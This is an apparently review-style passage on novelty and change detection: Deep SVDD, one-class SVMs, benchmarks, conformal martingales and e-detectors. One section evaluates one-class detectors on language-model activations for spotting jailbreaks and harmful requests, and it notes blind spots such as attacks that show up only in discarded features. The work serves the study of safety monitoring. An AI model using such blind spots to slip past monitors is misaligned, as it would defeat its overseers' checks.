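The pixel-by-pixel distance between two images also often fails to reflect how similar they look. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes, but the image looks the same to a person. Similarly, two sentences with the same meaning may have no words in common.

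### Two ways to get better features

The usual remedy is to describe each input by features from a neural network. A network trained to classify photographs, for example, computes a list of numbers from each image just before classifying it, and images of similar things tend to get similar lists. The operator collects these lists for normal images and fits an ordinary one-class SVM to them. This takes little computation because someone else has already trained the network, though not to detect novelties.

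Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, instead trained the network for the task. Their method, Deep SVDD, takes over the idea of SVDD, which encloses the data in the smallest possible ball, but replaces the fixed feature space of a kernel with one that the network learns. Let φ(x; W) be the output of a network with weights W, and let a be the centre of the ball and R its radius. For n training points, the problem is:

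minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − a‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖².

The first term keeps the ball small, and the second penalizes each training point outside it. The third penalizes large weights, where Wⱼ contains the weights of layer j and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The ν-property of the one-class SVM still holds, meaning that at most a fraction ν of the training points lies outside the ball when the radius is optimal.

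When almost all the training data are normal, Ruff and colleagues recommend a simpler version without a radius:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − a‖² + (λ/2) Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖².

In both versions, the score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre. To map many different normal images close to one point, the network has to learn the features they share, so an image without those features should end up further away. The model stores no support vectors, so its size doesn't grow with the training set.

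### Collapse to a single point

The objective has an easy but useless solution, in which the network maps every input to the centre. All the distances are then zero and the ball shrinks to a point. Training looks successful, but novelties get the same score as normal data.

Suppose a network has a single unit, φ(x) = wx + b, where x is the brightness of an image, and the centre is fixed at 3. Training can set w = 0 and b = 3. The normal images, with a brightness between 40 and 60, then all map to 3, and so does the technician's test object at 95. Without the bias term b, the best w is about 0.059 for readings spread evenly between 40 and 60. The normal images then map to values between 2.4 and 3.6, and the test object maps to 5.6, well away from the centre.

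Ruff and colleagues prove that a bias term in any hidden layer makes collapse possible, so Deep SVDD networks have no bias terms. They also rule out activation functions that level off at a non-zero value. The sigmoid function is almost exactly 1 for every input between 40 and 60, so a later layer can multiply it by 3 and get a constant output, just as it could with a bias term. The ReLU function, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, doesn't have this fault.

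Before training starts, Ruff and colleagues run some training data through the network and fix the centre at the mean of the outputs. If training could move the centre, setting it and every weight to zero would be a trivial solution.

These proofs identify designs that can collapse, but they don't show that every other design is safe. A large network without bias terms might still map all its training images very close to the centre. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the prevention of collapse a "recurring question". *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes preventing it more directly, by adding a penalty whenever the outputs for a batch of training inputs vary too little. With this penalty, the network can have bias terms again. The paper also proposes injecting noise as an alternative.

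*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the defects of Deep SVDD. It also criticises the method for setting the centre and radius by rules of thumb rather than through the optimisation. There is a good reason to set the centre this way, though, since it prevents the simplest kind of collapse.

### Digits and photographs

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, which each have ten classes. They trained on one class at a time, with 5,000 to 6,000 images, and used the other nine as novelties in the test.

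On the digits, the simpler version of Deep SVDD had an average AUC of 0.948, compared with 0.913 for a one-class SVM. On the photographs, both averaged 0.648. Deep SVDD did better on seven of the ten classes, but the one-class SVM did better by larger margins on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues suggest that photographs in these three classes have a strong overall layout, such as street below and sky above, which a network built to find local details may miss.

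The comparison slightly favoured the one-class SVM, because the team used some labelled test images to choose its kernel width. Even so, training the network for the task brought no gain on average for photographs, a kind of data that was thought to need learned features. For images of birds, the AUCs were 0.500 and 0.508, about what guessing would give.

### How the one-class SVM ranks

The ranking of any two methods can change from one data set to the next, so researchers have assembled large benchmarks. These mostly contain tables of numbers, such as records of card payments or readings from machines. *ADBench* (2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 data sets and became the standard benchmark.

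*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 57 data sets in ADBench are too few and that many are alike. Some are near-duplicates, and nearly half have fewer than 20 features. The paper's main criticism is that the anomalies mostly look like random noise added to all the features at once. Such points are far from everything else, so measuring the distance to a point's nearest neighbours does almost as well as the most elaborate methods.

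Their own collection has 2,446 data sets. The anomalies are real events such as faults and frauds in 790 of them, members of other classes in 856, and artificial in 800. The team trained 14 detectors on half of the normal points in each data set and tested them on the other half and all the anomalies. They ranked the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most of the points that a detector scores as most anomalous are anomalies. A lower average rank is better.

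| Detector | Average rank among 14 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer, a pretrained network | 4.84 | 69% |
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | 4.88 | 68% |
| Local outlier factor | 6.20 | 58% |
| Distance to the kth nearest neighbour | 6.68 | 55% |
| One-class SVM | 8.15 | 44% |
| Isolation forest | 9.56 | 34% |

The one-class SVM came tenth, but the competition was strong because the team picked most of the detectors from the top two places in earlier comparisons. They also averaged each classical method's results over a range of settings. The rank therefore reflects how the method performs for a user who chooses the kernel width with little guidance, and the width strongly affects the results.

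OutFormer largely avoids that problem because it needs no fitting or tuning for a new data set. Networks trained from scratch on each data set did worse than many of the classical methods, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the networks' sensitivity to settings.

Two other comparisons include Deep SVDD, which was not among the 14. *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives average ranks of 15.7 for Deep SVDD, 15.9 for the one-class SVM, 14.4 for a nearest-neighbour method and 2.7 for the best of the paper's own methods. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) uses 47 data sets. Deep SVDD and the one-class SVM each had the higher AUC on eight of the first 16 in alphabetical order. The one-class SVM's AUC ranged from 0.996 on breast cancer data to 0.474 on glass samples, which is slightly worse than guessing.

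Each column of a table is usually a meaningful feature already, so a network can improve on the raw data less than it can for images or text. These results are therefore a poor guide to how a one-class boundary performs on a network's features.

### Boundaries inside language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. An operator can fit a boundary around the activations for ordinary text and flag any that fall outside it.

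In *Conversational Context Classification*, Pan (2026) fitted one-class SVMs to the activations of two models with about three billion parameters, using 20 statements about AI, and tested whether the SVMs could tell new questions about AI from questions such as how to mix a margarita. They did very well on some layers. But there were only 20 test questions, and even a perfect score on 20 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%. Questions like the margarita one are also easy to tell apart from questions about AI.

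Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They used six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters and about 206,000 safe examples for each. For every example, they recorded the activations at the last token of the model's response, in a layer past the middle of the network. The novelties were hateful language, requests for harmful content, and attacks designed to bypass a model's safety training. The safe examples included the harmless parts of the test collections, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising where a text came from.

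Their own detectors begin with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Typically, 4,096 activations become 16,384 features, about 100 of which are active. The simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, sorts the safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. It scores a new text by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. Within a cluster, the safe examples vary in few directions. For three of the models, about 20 directions accounted for 90% of the variation, so distance is more informative there than one would expect from the number of features.

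The table gives the range over the six models. The last column is the share of unsafe cases detected when the threshold allows 5% false alarms.

| Detector | AUC | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.972–0.993 | 87.6%–96.4% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.780–0.942 | 34.3%–72.5% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.762–0.937 | 26.4%–67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.756–0.914 | 26.4%–64.1% |
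| One-class SVM | 0.756–0.886 | 18.5%–69.4% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.389–0.665 | 2.2%–11.6% |

The one-class SVM clearly detects some difference between safe and unsafe responses, but its AUC makes it look more useful than it is. On LLaMA3-8B its AUC was 0.841, yet it detected only 18.5% of the unsafe cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. If one response in a hundred were unsafe, it would raise about 27 false alarms for every correct one, or about seven on Ministral-8B, where it detected 69.4%. It also uses activations from the end of the response, so it can raise an alarm only after the model has written the response.

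Deep SVDD did worse than guessing on three of the models, and its results varied widely between training runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that its training failed to find useful features. Collapse is one possible explanation, but they do not report checking for it.

Taking activations from a single token may lose information about the rest of the text. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses all the tokens and reports better detection of unfamiliar text for models that summarise or translate. An example of unfamiliar text is a recipe given to a model trained to summarise news.

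### A boundary outside the monitored model

Ganguly and colleagues took their features from three separate, general-purpose networks that turn text into lists of numbers. For each prompt and each network, they computed four statistics about the prompt's nearest neighbours, such as whether it lies close to any of the reference prompts. They fitted a one-class SVM to these twelve numbers, computed for about 40,000 harmless instructions and questions.

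With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval collection, the detector flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests that Chen and colleagues also used, it flagged 87.6% of harmless prompts when set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. Its AUC on BeaverTails was 0.608, compared with 0.853 for DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples.

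The detector probably did better on the offensive posts because they are tweets, while all the harmless examples in the test were instructions and questions. A detector that only recognised tweets would have done well on that test. The harmful requests in BeaverTails look like ordinary questions, and the detector did not do well on them.

Two of the four statistics also depend on the other prompts in the test batch. If a batch contains many similar attacks, each attack has close neighbours among them, but few or no harmless reference prompts are that close. The method is therefore partly a change detector, and the results don't show how well it would detect one attack among a thousand ordinary prompts.

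### What the features leave out

A more basic problem for every detector of this kind is that a network learns to keep what helps with its training task and may discard what makes an input novel. Suppose a network learns to find tumours on images from scanners of different brightness. It does best by ignoring brightness, so two images that differ only in brightness may get identical features. If they do, no boundary can accept one and reject the other, and comparing two windows of features won't reveal a change in brightness either.

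In that example the loss might not matter, because the right answer doesn't depend on brightness. The loss is serious if the images show a kind of tumour absent from the training data and the network gives it the same features as healthy tissue. The model then classifies the tissue as healthy, and a detector that uses the model's features cannot detect the mistake.

There is some evidence of this kind of loss. Ganguly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Uppaal and others, which found that pretrained language models are often better at detecting unfamiliar text before fine-tuning for a task. Texts from one domain form a neat cluster in the pretrained model. Fine-tuning breaks up the cluster, and unfamiliar texts can then fall between the pieces, where they are harder to detect.

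FreqMask-KM keeps only the features that are most often active on safe text, and for one of the six models the best number to keep was just 25. Discarding the rest raised the AUC from 0.781 to 0.900 on one large model and from 0.766 to 0.856 on another, so most of the discarded features were probably noise. But the method always discards features that are never active on safe text, so an attack that showed up only in such a feature would get a normal score.

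The results of Chen and colleagues also provide the best reply to the objection. On the smallest model, none of the one-class methods reached an AUC of 0.80, but a simple linear classifier trained on unsafe examples reached 0.982. The activations therefore still contained the difference between safe and unsafe text. The one-class methods failed because they could not learn from safe data alone which of the many differences between texts were important. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude in their theory that safe data can be used to measure how well a detector has learned the shape of safe text, but not whether that shape separates safe text from unsafe text.

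This reply covers only the kinds of harm they tested. Nobody can train a classifier to check whether the activations preserve a novelty that has not yet appeared. A language model has to predict every kind of text, so it probably discards less information than a network trained only to find tumours.

Operators can also take features from a separate general-purpose network, as Ganguly and colleagues did, so that the detector doesn't miss everything the model misses. But features that preserve more information also preserve more harmless differences. Chen and colleagues added two collections of harmless text of a kind missing from the training data. FreqMask-KM correctly treated these texts as unfamiliar, but its AUC fell from between 0.762 and 0.937 to between 0.265 and 0.750. On four of the six models, it was then close to the level of guessing or below it.

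They could fix this by adjusting the scores in each cluster with 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, which raised the AUC of FreqMask-KM to at least 0.962 on every model. But an operator can collect those examples only after the new kind of text has arrived and somebody has labelled it. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples did almost as well, with an AUC of at least 0.953.

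## 2021 to 2026: controlling false alarms when testing never stops

A deployed model may run for years, but most of the tests described so far limit the false alarm rate only for a single comparison. If an operator applies a test at the 5% level to 1,000 separate windows and nothing changes, about 50 will give a false alarm. A hospital that fills one window a day would get a false alarm about every 20 days.

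Kifer and colleagues set thresholds that account for repeated testing, but only over a stream length fixed in advance. At 200 images a day, the guarantee of a size(50,000, 0.05) test ends after 250 days. The Bonferroni correction also requires a known number of tests. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, a 2026 paper on health monitoring by smartphone, found the correction stricter than necessary because successive windows share most of their data. The paper instead sets the threshold by simulation to limit the chance of any false alarm within a moving period of days.

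### Rare false alarms, or probably none

Someone monitoring an endless stream can aim for a long average time between false alarms, or for a small chance, such as 1%, of ever raising one. Statisticians call the first measure the average run length, and *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) traces it to the 1954 paper that introduced the CUSUM chart.

A monitor with a finite average run length (the average wait until a false alarm) is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. If there were any chance of a false alarm never coming, the average wait would be infinite.

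A long average run length also doesn't prevent early false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm immediately in half of all streams, and after two million points in the other half, has an average run length of about a million. Some newer methods limit the chance of these early alarms. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), an alarm threshold of A gives an average run length of at least A, and the chance of a false alarm within the first m points is at most m/A. With A equal to a million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 50,000 points is at most 5%.

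Both aims cost time. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the best possible delay after a late change is about

log(γ)/KL

for an average run length of γ, and about

log(T)/KL

when the monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm and the change comes after T points. The logarithms are natural, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. If mean brightness rises by one standard deviation, KL is 0.5, so a tenfold increase in γ or T adds about 4.6 images to the delay. For a rise of a fifth of a standard deviation, it adds about 115.

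The second delay grows with T because a total risk of 1% has to cover the whole future. Later periods get less of that risk, so a later alarm needs stronger evidence. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that no detector can avoid this growth, even one that knows both distributions.

### Betting on the ranks of novelty scores

Conformal test martingales limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for data from any distribution. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) reports that they were first used in 2005 to detect changes. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues proposed using them to decide when a deployed model needs retraining.

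The method begins with a novelty score, which can come from a one-class SVM fitted to separate data. For the nth point it computes

p = (number of earlier points with a lower score + θ) / n,

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. (If other points have exactly the same score, θ is multiplied by the number of points that share it, including the new one.) Unusual images have low one-class SVM scores, so they get low p-values.

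If nothing has changed and every order of the points is equally likely, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Kifer and colleagues used the same argument about orders for their thresholds. It works here for images because the one-class SVM has reduced each image to one number. With p-values, the operator also no longer needs to know the normal flag rate, which counting flags required.

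The monitor then bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. The average factor is 1 when p is evenly spread, so the bet is fair.

Suppose an operator has scores for 19 held-out normal images and always bets on low p-values, so the factor is 1.5 − p. A software update takes effect after the third new image.

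| New image | n | Lower scores | θ | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 22 | 17 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 23 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 24 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| 6 | 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.53 |

The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100. If nothing changes, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%, a result known as Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting once it has 100. The bets are fair, so its average wealth can't exceed 1. If more than 1% of such monitors reached 100, they alone would push the average above 1.

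In the example, an alarm needs at least ten more images, because no factor can exceed 1.5. A long run of slightly low ranks is enough to raise an alarm, even if no single image is strange enough to count as a novelty, so the same score that detects novelties also detects changes. The software package in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) works this way, converting an anomaly detector's scores into p-values and feeding them to a martingale.

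An operator doesn't know whether the scores will fall or rise. Vovk and colleagues therefore divide the initial wealth equally among the three values of ε and redistribute 1% of the total evenly at each step.

They tested this on chemical measurements of wine, using 1,000 white wines for training and 1,000 for calibration before switching to red. With the distance to the nearest training example as the novelty score, the median alarm came at the 29th red wine. Scores based on the errors of a model that predicts wine quality took longer, with a median of 55 red wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest, and they required the true quality ratings. The test was easy because red and white wines differ greatly.

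Bets on low or high p-values can miss some changes. If a scanner gets stuck on one ordinary image whose score lies exactly in the middle, the p-values bunch around 0.5 and these bets gain nothing. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas divide the wealth among many betting functions, some of which can gain when p-values gather in the middle.

### Why a late change is hard to detect

A series of fair bets usually reduces the monitor's wealth. A p-value of 0 followed by a p-value of 1 multiplies wealth by 1.5 and then by 0.5, which turns 1 into 0.75. The average wealth over all possible streams stays at 1 because wealth grows enormously on a very few of them. When Vovk and colleagues simulated a million points without a change, the median final wealth was about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. Raising that to 100 would take nearly 9,800 images even if every bet multiplied wealth by the maximum of 1.5.

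In one case that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas analyse, the detection delay is almost certain to exceed 9% of the time before the change, or 900 points if the change comes after 10,000. They fix this by starting a new bet at every point and giving each a share of the initial wealth, with the shares adding up to at most 1, so that a bet starting just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, this shortened the delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that came latest in the stream.

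Liu and colleagues divide the wealth in a similar way. The bet that starts at the first image gets 37% of it, and the bet that starts at the 1,000th gets 0.0015%. To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, the first bet must grow by a factor of 54 to trigger an alarm alone, and the later one by a factor of about 1.4 million. If each image multiplies a bet's wealth by 1.47, the later bet needs about 26 more images than the first. This extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs.

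Liu and colleagues also address a second cause of delay, which is that images from the updated machine make one another look normal as more of them join the comparison. In the table above, for example, image 4 already scores lower than image 5. Comparing every new image with a fixed reference set avoids this, but the reference images may be slightly unrepresentative, and a monitor that bets on that difference could accumulate winnings even when nothing has changed. A method by Shaer and others therefore makes a deduction for each bet based on how unrepresentative the reference set might be, and Liu and colleagues keep this deduction.

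With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence, the correction cancels any shift that moves the average p-value by less than 0.043. For normally distributed scores, the method therefore can't reliably detect a shift smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations, however long it runs.

In their simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the earlier method's median delay was 24 points when the change came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 points. The new method detected 90% of those late changes within 72 points, while the earlier method took 245 points to detect the same share. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 for the new method and 245 for the earlier one. That test used an image classifier's uncertainty as the score, so the monitor needed no labels.

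Very early changes are hard to detect. If the scanner changes after ten images, the stream looks almost the same as one that came from the new scanner all along. More images from the new scanner don't help, because the monitor has too few from the old one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if a monitor limits its chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever distribution the data come from, it can't be guaranteed to detect every change that occurs after a fixed number of points.

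### Adding new money at every step

An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can avoid the growing delay. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe a gambler who receives one extra dollar each day and bets it on a change from that day on. The total M then follows a simple rule:

new M = factor × (old M + 1).

With the six factors from the table, M takes the values 0.88, 2.44, 2.41, 5.01, 8.72 and 14.39. If nothing had changed, its expected value after six steps would be 6, the total amount added.

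An e-detector is any non-negative quantity M whose average value when monitoring stops is at most the average number of steps taken, whatever the stopping rule. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000. M is then at least 1,000 when monitoring stops, so the average number of steps taken must also be at least 1,000. A user can therefore set the threshold without simulation.

For most monitors, the time to a false alarm is far from the average. Vovk and colleagues ran this procedure 100,000 times on data with no change, using a threshold of one million. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.13 million points, but a quarter of the runs had one within 320,000.

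Shin and colleagues' method can also monitor a flag rate. Suppose a one-class SVM flags at most 5% of normal images, and the operator wants to detect a doubling of that rate. Each flagged image gets a factor of 2 and each accepted one a factor of 0.947. At a 5% flag rate, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, or 1, so the bet is fair. With a threshold of 10,000, false alarms are at least 10,000 images apart on average, and the method raises an alarm roughly 240 images after the rate doubles.

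The researchers also applied the method to the wins and losses of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed that the chance of winning a game was at most 49% before a change and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned to the team. In a simulation where a coin's chance of heads rose from 50% to 60%, the worst average delay was 91 flips for a CUSUM chart that was given the new probability and 124 for a standard method that had to estimate it. The e-detectors' delays fell between the two, although they weren't given the new probability either.

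### Adjusting to harmless input changes

All these monitors can raise an alarm for an input change that does not worsen the model's performance. For example, if the model works equally well on dense and other breast tissue, it does not need retraining when the screening van moves to a district with more dense tissue. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) developed *WATCH* to adapt to mild input changes while still detecting harmful ones.

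*WATCH* begins as an ordinary conformal test martingale. Its score is usually the size of the model's error, so it requires labels. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, using distances to their nearest neighbours. When this second martingale detects a change, *WATCH* starts reweighting the earlier data to match the new inputs. It estimates the weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

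In the van example, women with dense tissue go from 50% to 80% of the stream, so each of their earlier images gets a weight of 1.6 and each of the others gets 0.4. Suppose 10% of the earlier dense images and 2% of the others have larger errors than a new image. The new image's ordinary p-value is about 6%, and its weighted p-value is about 8.4%. If the weights are correct and the right answer for each input hasn't changed, the weighted p-values are again evenly spread.

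Prinster and colleagues tested *WATCH* on data from a survey of medical spending, with a mild input change after 500 of 3,000 points. The model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, so no alarm was needed. The ordinary martingale raised one, but *WATCH* did not. On photographs with artificially altered brightness, *WATCH* raised an alarm only for the most severe of the three changes.

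The table below gives the average delays when they instead changed the relation between inputs and labels. The last column shows an earlier method that directly tests whether the model's prediction intervals fail too often.

| Data | *WATCH* | Ordinary martingale | Direct test of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

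Adapting to harmless changes therefore barely slowed detection. Comparing the two martingales can also help explain an alarm. If only the error-based one raises an alarm, the rule linking inputs to labels has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to work. But the guarantee on false alarms assumes correct weights, so an alarm can also mean that the classifier estimated them badly. A later version of the paper corrected the main theorem, which had left out a condition needed for the weighted p-values to be independent.

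Researchers have also tried these monitors on classifiers that screen text for harmful content. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a conformal martingale at one setting detected every shift for classifiers built on encoders, which only read text. It detected 57% to 77% of shifts for classifiers built on decoders, which can also generate text, because these classifiers' scores vary more when nothing has changed.

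### Daily cycles and repeated users

Conformal martingales require every order of the points to be equally likely, and real streams often break this condition. Neighbouring points tend to be alike, so a window contains less information than its size suggests. If the correlation between neighbours is r, and it falls to r² for points two steps apart, r³ for three and so on, a window of n points is worth about

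n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. The table shows what this does to a comparison of two windows' means when the operator ignores the correlation.

| Correlation between neighbours | Effective size of 1,000 points | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 818 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 53 | 65% |

Repeat users have a similar effect. If 50 people each send 20 inputs, and any two inputs from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 inputs carry about as much information as 208 independent ones.

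Daily cycles can also cause false alarms. Suppose a one-class SVM flags 3.75% of a hospital's 800 daytime images and 10% of its 200 night-time emergency images, or 5% overall. The earlier rule of raising an alarm at 16 flags in 200 images would then produce an alarm on about 86% of nights. A window that covers a whole day avoids this but takes five times as many images to fill.

Shin and colleagues need a limit on the chance of a flag given everything that came before, though they don't assume independence. Gardner and colleagues' seizure detector, for example, flagged 10% of normal windows overall but 30% of those that followed a flag. A bet designed to detect a doubling from 10% has a factor of 2 for a flag and 0.889 for no flag. After a flag, its average factor is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.889, or 1.22, so the bet is no longer fair. Setting the limit at 30% would restore the guarantee, but the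 monitor might then miss a doubling of the overall rate.

It is better to use one pair of factors after a flag and another after an accepted window. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) generalizes this approach by betting against a model's predictions of what comes next given the past. However, the operator must have such a model, and an alarm may only mean that the model was wrong.

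Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new points in shuffled batches. Shuffling each day's images keeps the monitor from detecting the daily cycle, but the operator has to wait until the day is over. Shuffling also doesn't help when whole days differ, for example because one heavy user was active on Monday.

Other methods estimate the correlation and correct for it. In *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), a detector without correction always raised a false alarm when the noise was correlated. Raising the threshold helped when the correlation was mild, but strong correlation required first predicting each reading from earlier ones and then running the detector on the prediction errors. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) builds the correlation into the test. On network traffic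 it detected more changes than that two-step method, but allowing for correlation still made small changes harder to detect.

*Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2026) extends tests such as the maximum mean discrepancy to correlated data, including networks and curves. Its limit on false alarms is only approximate for a finite amount of data, whereas a conformal martingale's limit is exact when the martingale's assumptions hold.

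Many published tests of change detectors wouldn't reveal these problems. *CaDrift* (2026) checked three popular generators of artificial streams and found no correlation between successive points in any of them.

Results on real streams can be much worse. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), detectors with thresholds set on shuffled data raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on two real streams in their original order. Setting thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost every change the researchers introduced. Correlation explained only part of the problem. The inputs in each class also drifted throughout, so the streams had no stable period to use as a reference.

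## 2019 to 2026: whether an alarm shows that the model is failing

Conformal martingales and e-detectors limit how often a monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. But an operator usually wants to know whether the model now makes more mistakes. A monitor that receives only inputs can miss a complete failure of the model or correctly raise an alarm about a harmless change.

### Identical inputs, opposite answers

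Two hypothetical hospitals, A and B, receive the same stream of images and use the same model, which recalls every woman with a calcification larger than 5 mm. At hospital A this rule is always right. At hospital B the right answer for every image reverses on 1 March, so the model goes from always right to always wrong. This is unrealistic, but the extreme case keeps the argument simple.

A monitor that receives only the images gets the same data at both hospitals, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm at either. If the operator has limited false alarms at hospital A to 5%, the chance of detecting the failure at hospital B is also at most 5%. More images or a better test would not raise that limit. Neither would monitoring the model's outputs, because the model computes them from the images.

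Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) point out in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* that such monitors can detect a change in the rule linking inputs to labels only if the inputs change too. Input monitoring did detect such a change when Clalit's new LDH kit altered both the recorded values and the correct risk for a given value.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested this limit on seven real data streams, including electricity prices, weather and forest cover. They shuffled each stream to remove any existing changes, then introduced one change at a random moment, and repeated this 50 times for each stream and type of change. They ran one of the 14 detectors, ABCD, in two versions. One monitors a classifier's errors, so it needs the correct labels, while the other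 monitors only the inputs. The table gives their average ranks for abrupt changes, based on a score that rewards finding changes in time and penalises false alarms. A low rank means only that a detector did better than most of the others.

| Change | ABCD on errors | ABCD on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Features arrive in a new order | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| One class relabelled as another | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| One class becomes rarer | 8.0 | 13.1 |
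| Values of one feature above its median disappear | 8.1 | 12.7 |

The results for reordered features and relabelled classes are as expected from the argument. The other two results are more worrying because those changes do alter the inputs. Making a class rarer by removing its examples also removes their inputs, so the detector could in principle have found this change. It may have failed because the change was too weak or the detector's settings were unsuitable, although Cerqueira and colleagues say it failed because the detector can't observe changes that affect only the labels.

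The comparison favours the detectors that monitor errors, since they received every correct label immediately. In breast screening those labels can take years.

### Correct alarms about harmless changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give simple examples of input changes that hardly matter. In one, the points of two classes follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −2 and 2. In the training data 70% of the points come from the class centred at 2, and later only 30% do. The mean of the stream falls from 0.8 to −0.8, which almost any change detector would soon flag. But the classes barely overlap, so the error rate of the best classifier for the training data rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

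They then move the centres to −1 and 1, so that the classes overlap much more. Suppose the class centred at 1 makes up 25% of the training data. If its share rises to 75%, the error rate roughly doubles, from 12.7% to 26.0%. If its share falls to 10%, the error rate drops to 8.7%. An alarm about a change in the inputs would be correct both times, but in the second case the model makes fewer errors than before.

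Images give similar results. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean MNIST digits, then checked whether its error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points when the digits were blurred by motion, crossed by a zigzag line, or moved within the image. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although a person would probably find those images the easiest of the three to read. They also added fog to photographs at three strengths, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful to a model that outputs a set of possible labels.

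How strange an input looks is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong, which is a problem for tests that use novelty scores to measure harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention one such test, by Kamulete, but prefer to measure the loss of accuracy itself.

### Seven detectors on eleven real streams

Lukats and colleagues tested which label-free detectors work on real data. They found 61 publications, but only ten proposed an algorithm that needed no labels, could handle many continuous measurements and was described fully enough to implement. They dropped three of the ten before the main experiments because two ran too slowly and the third compared random subsets of the features, which made its results depend mostly on the random seed.

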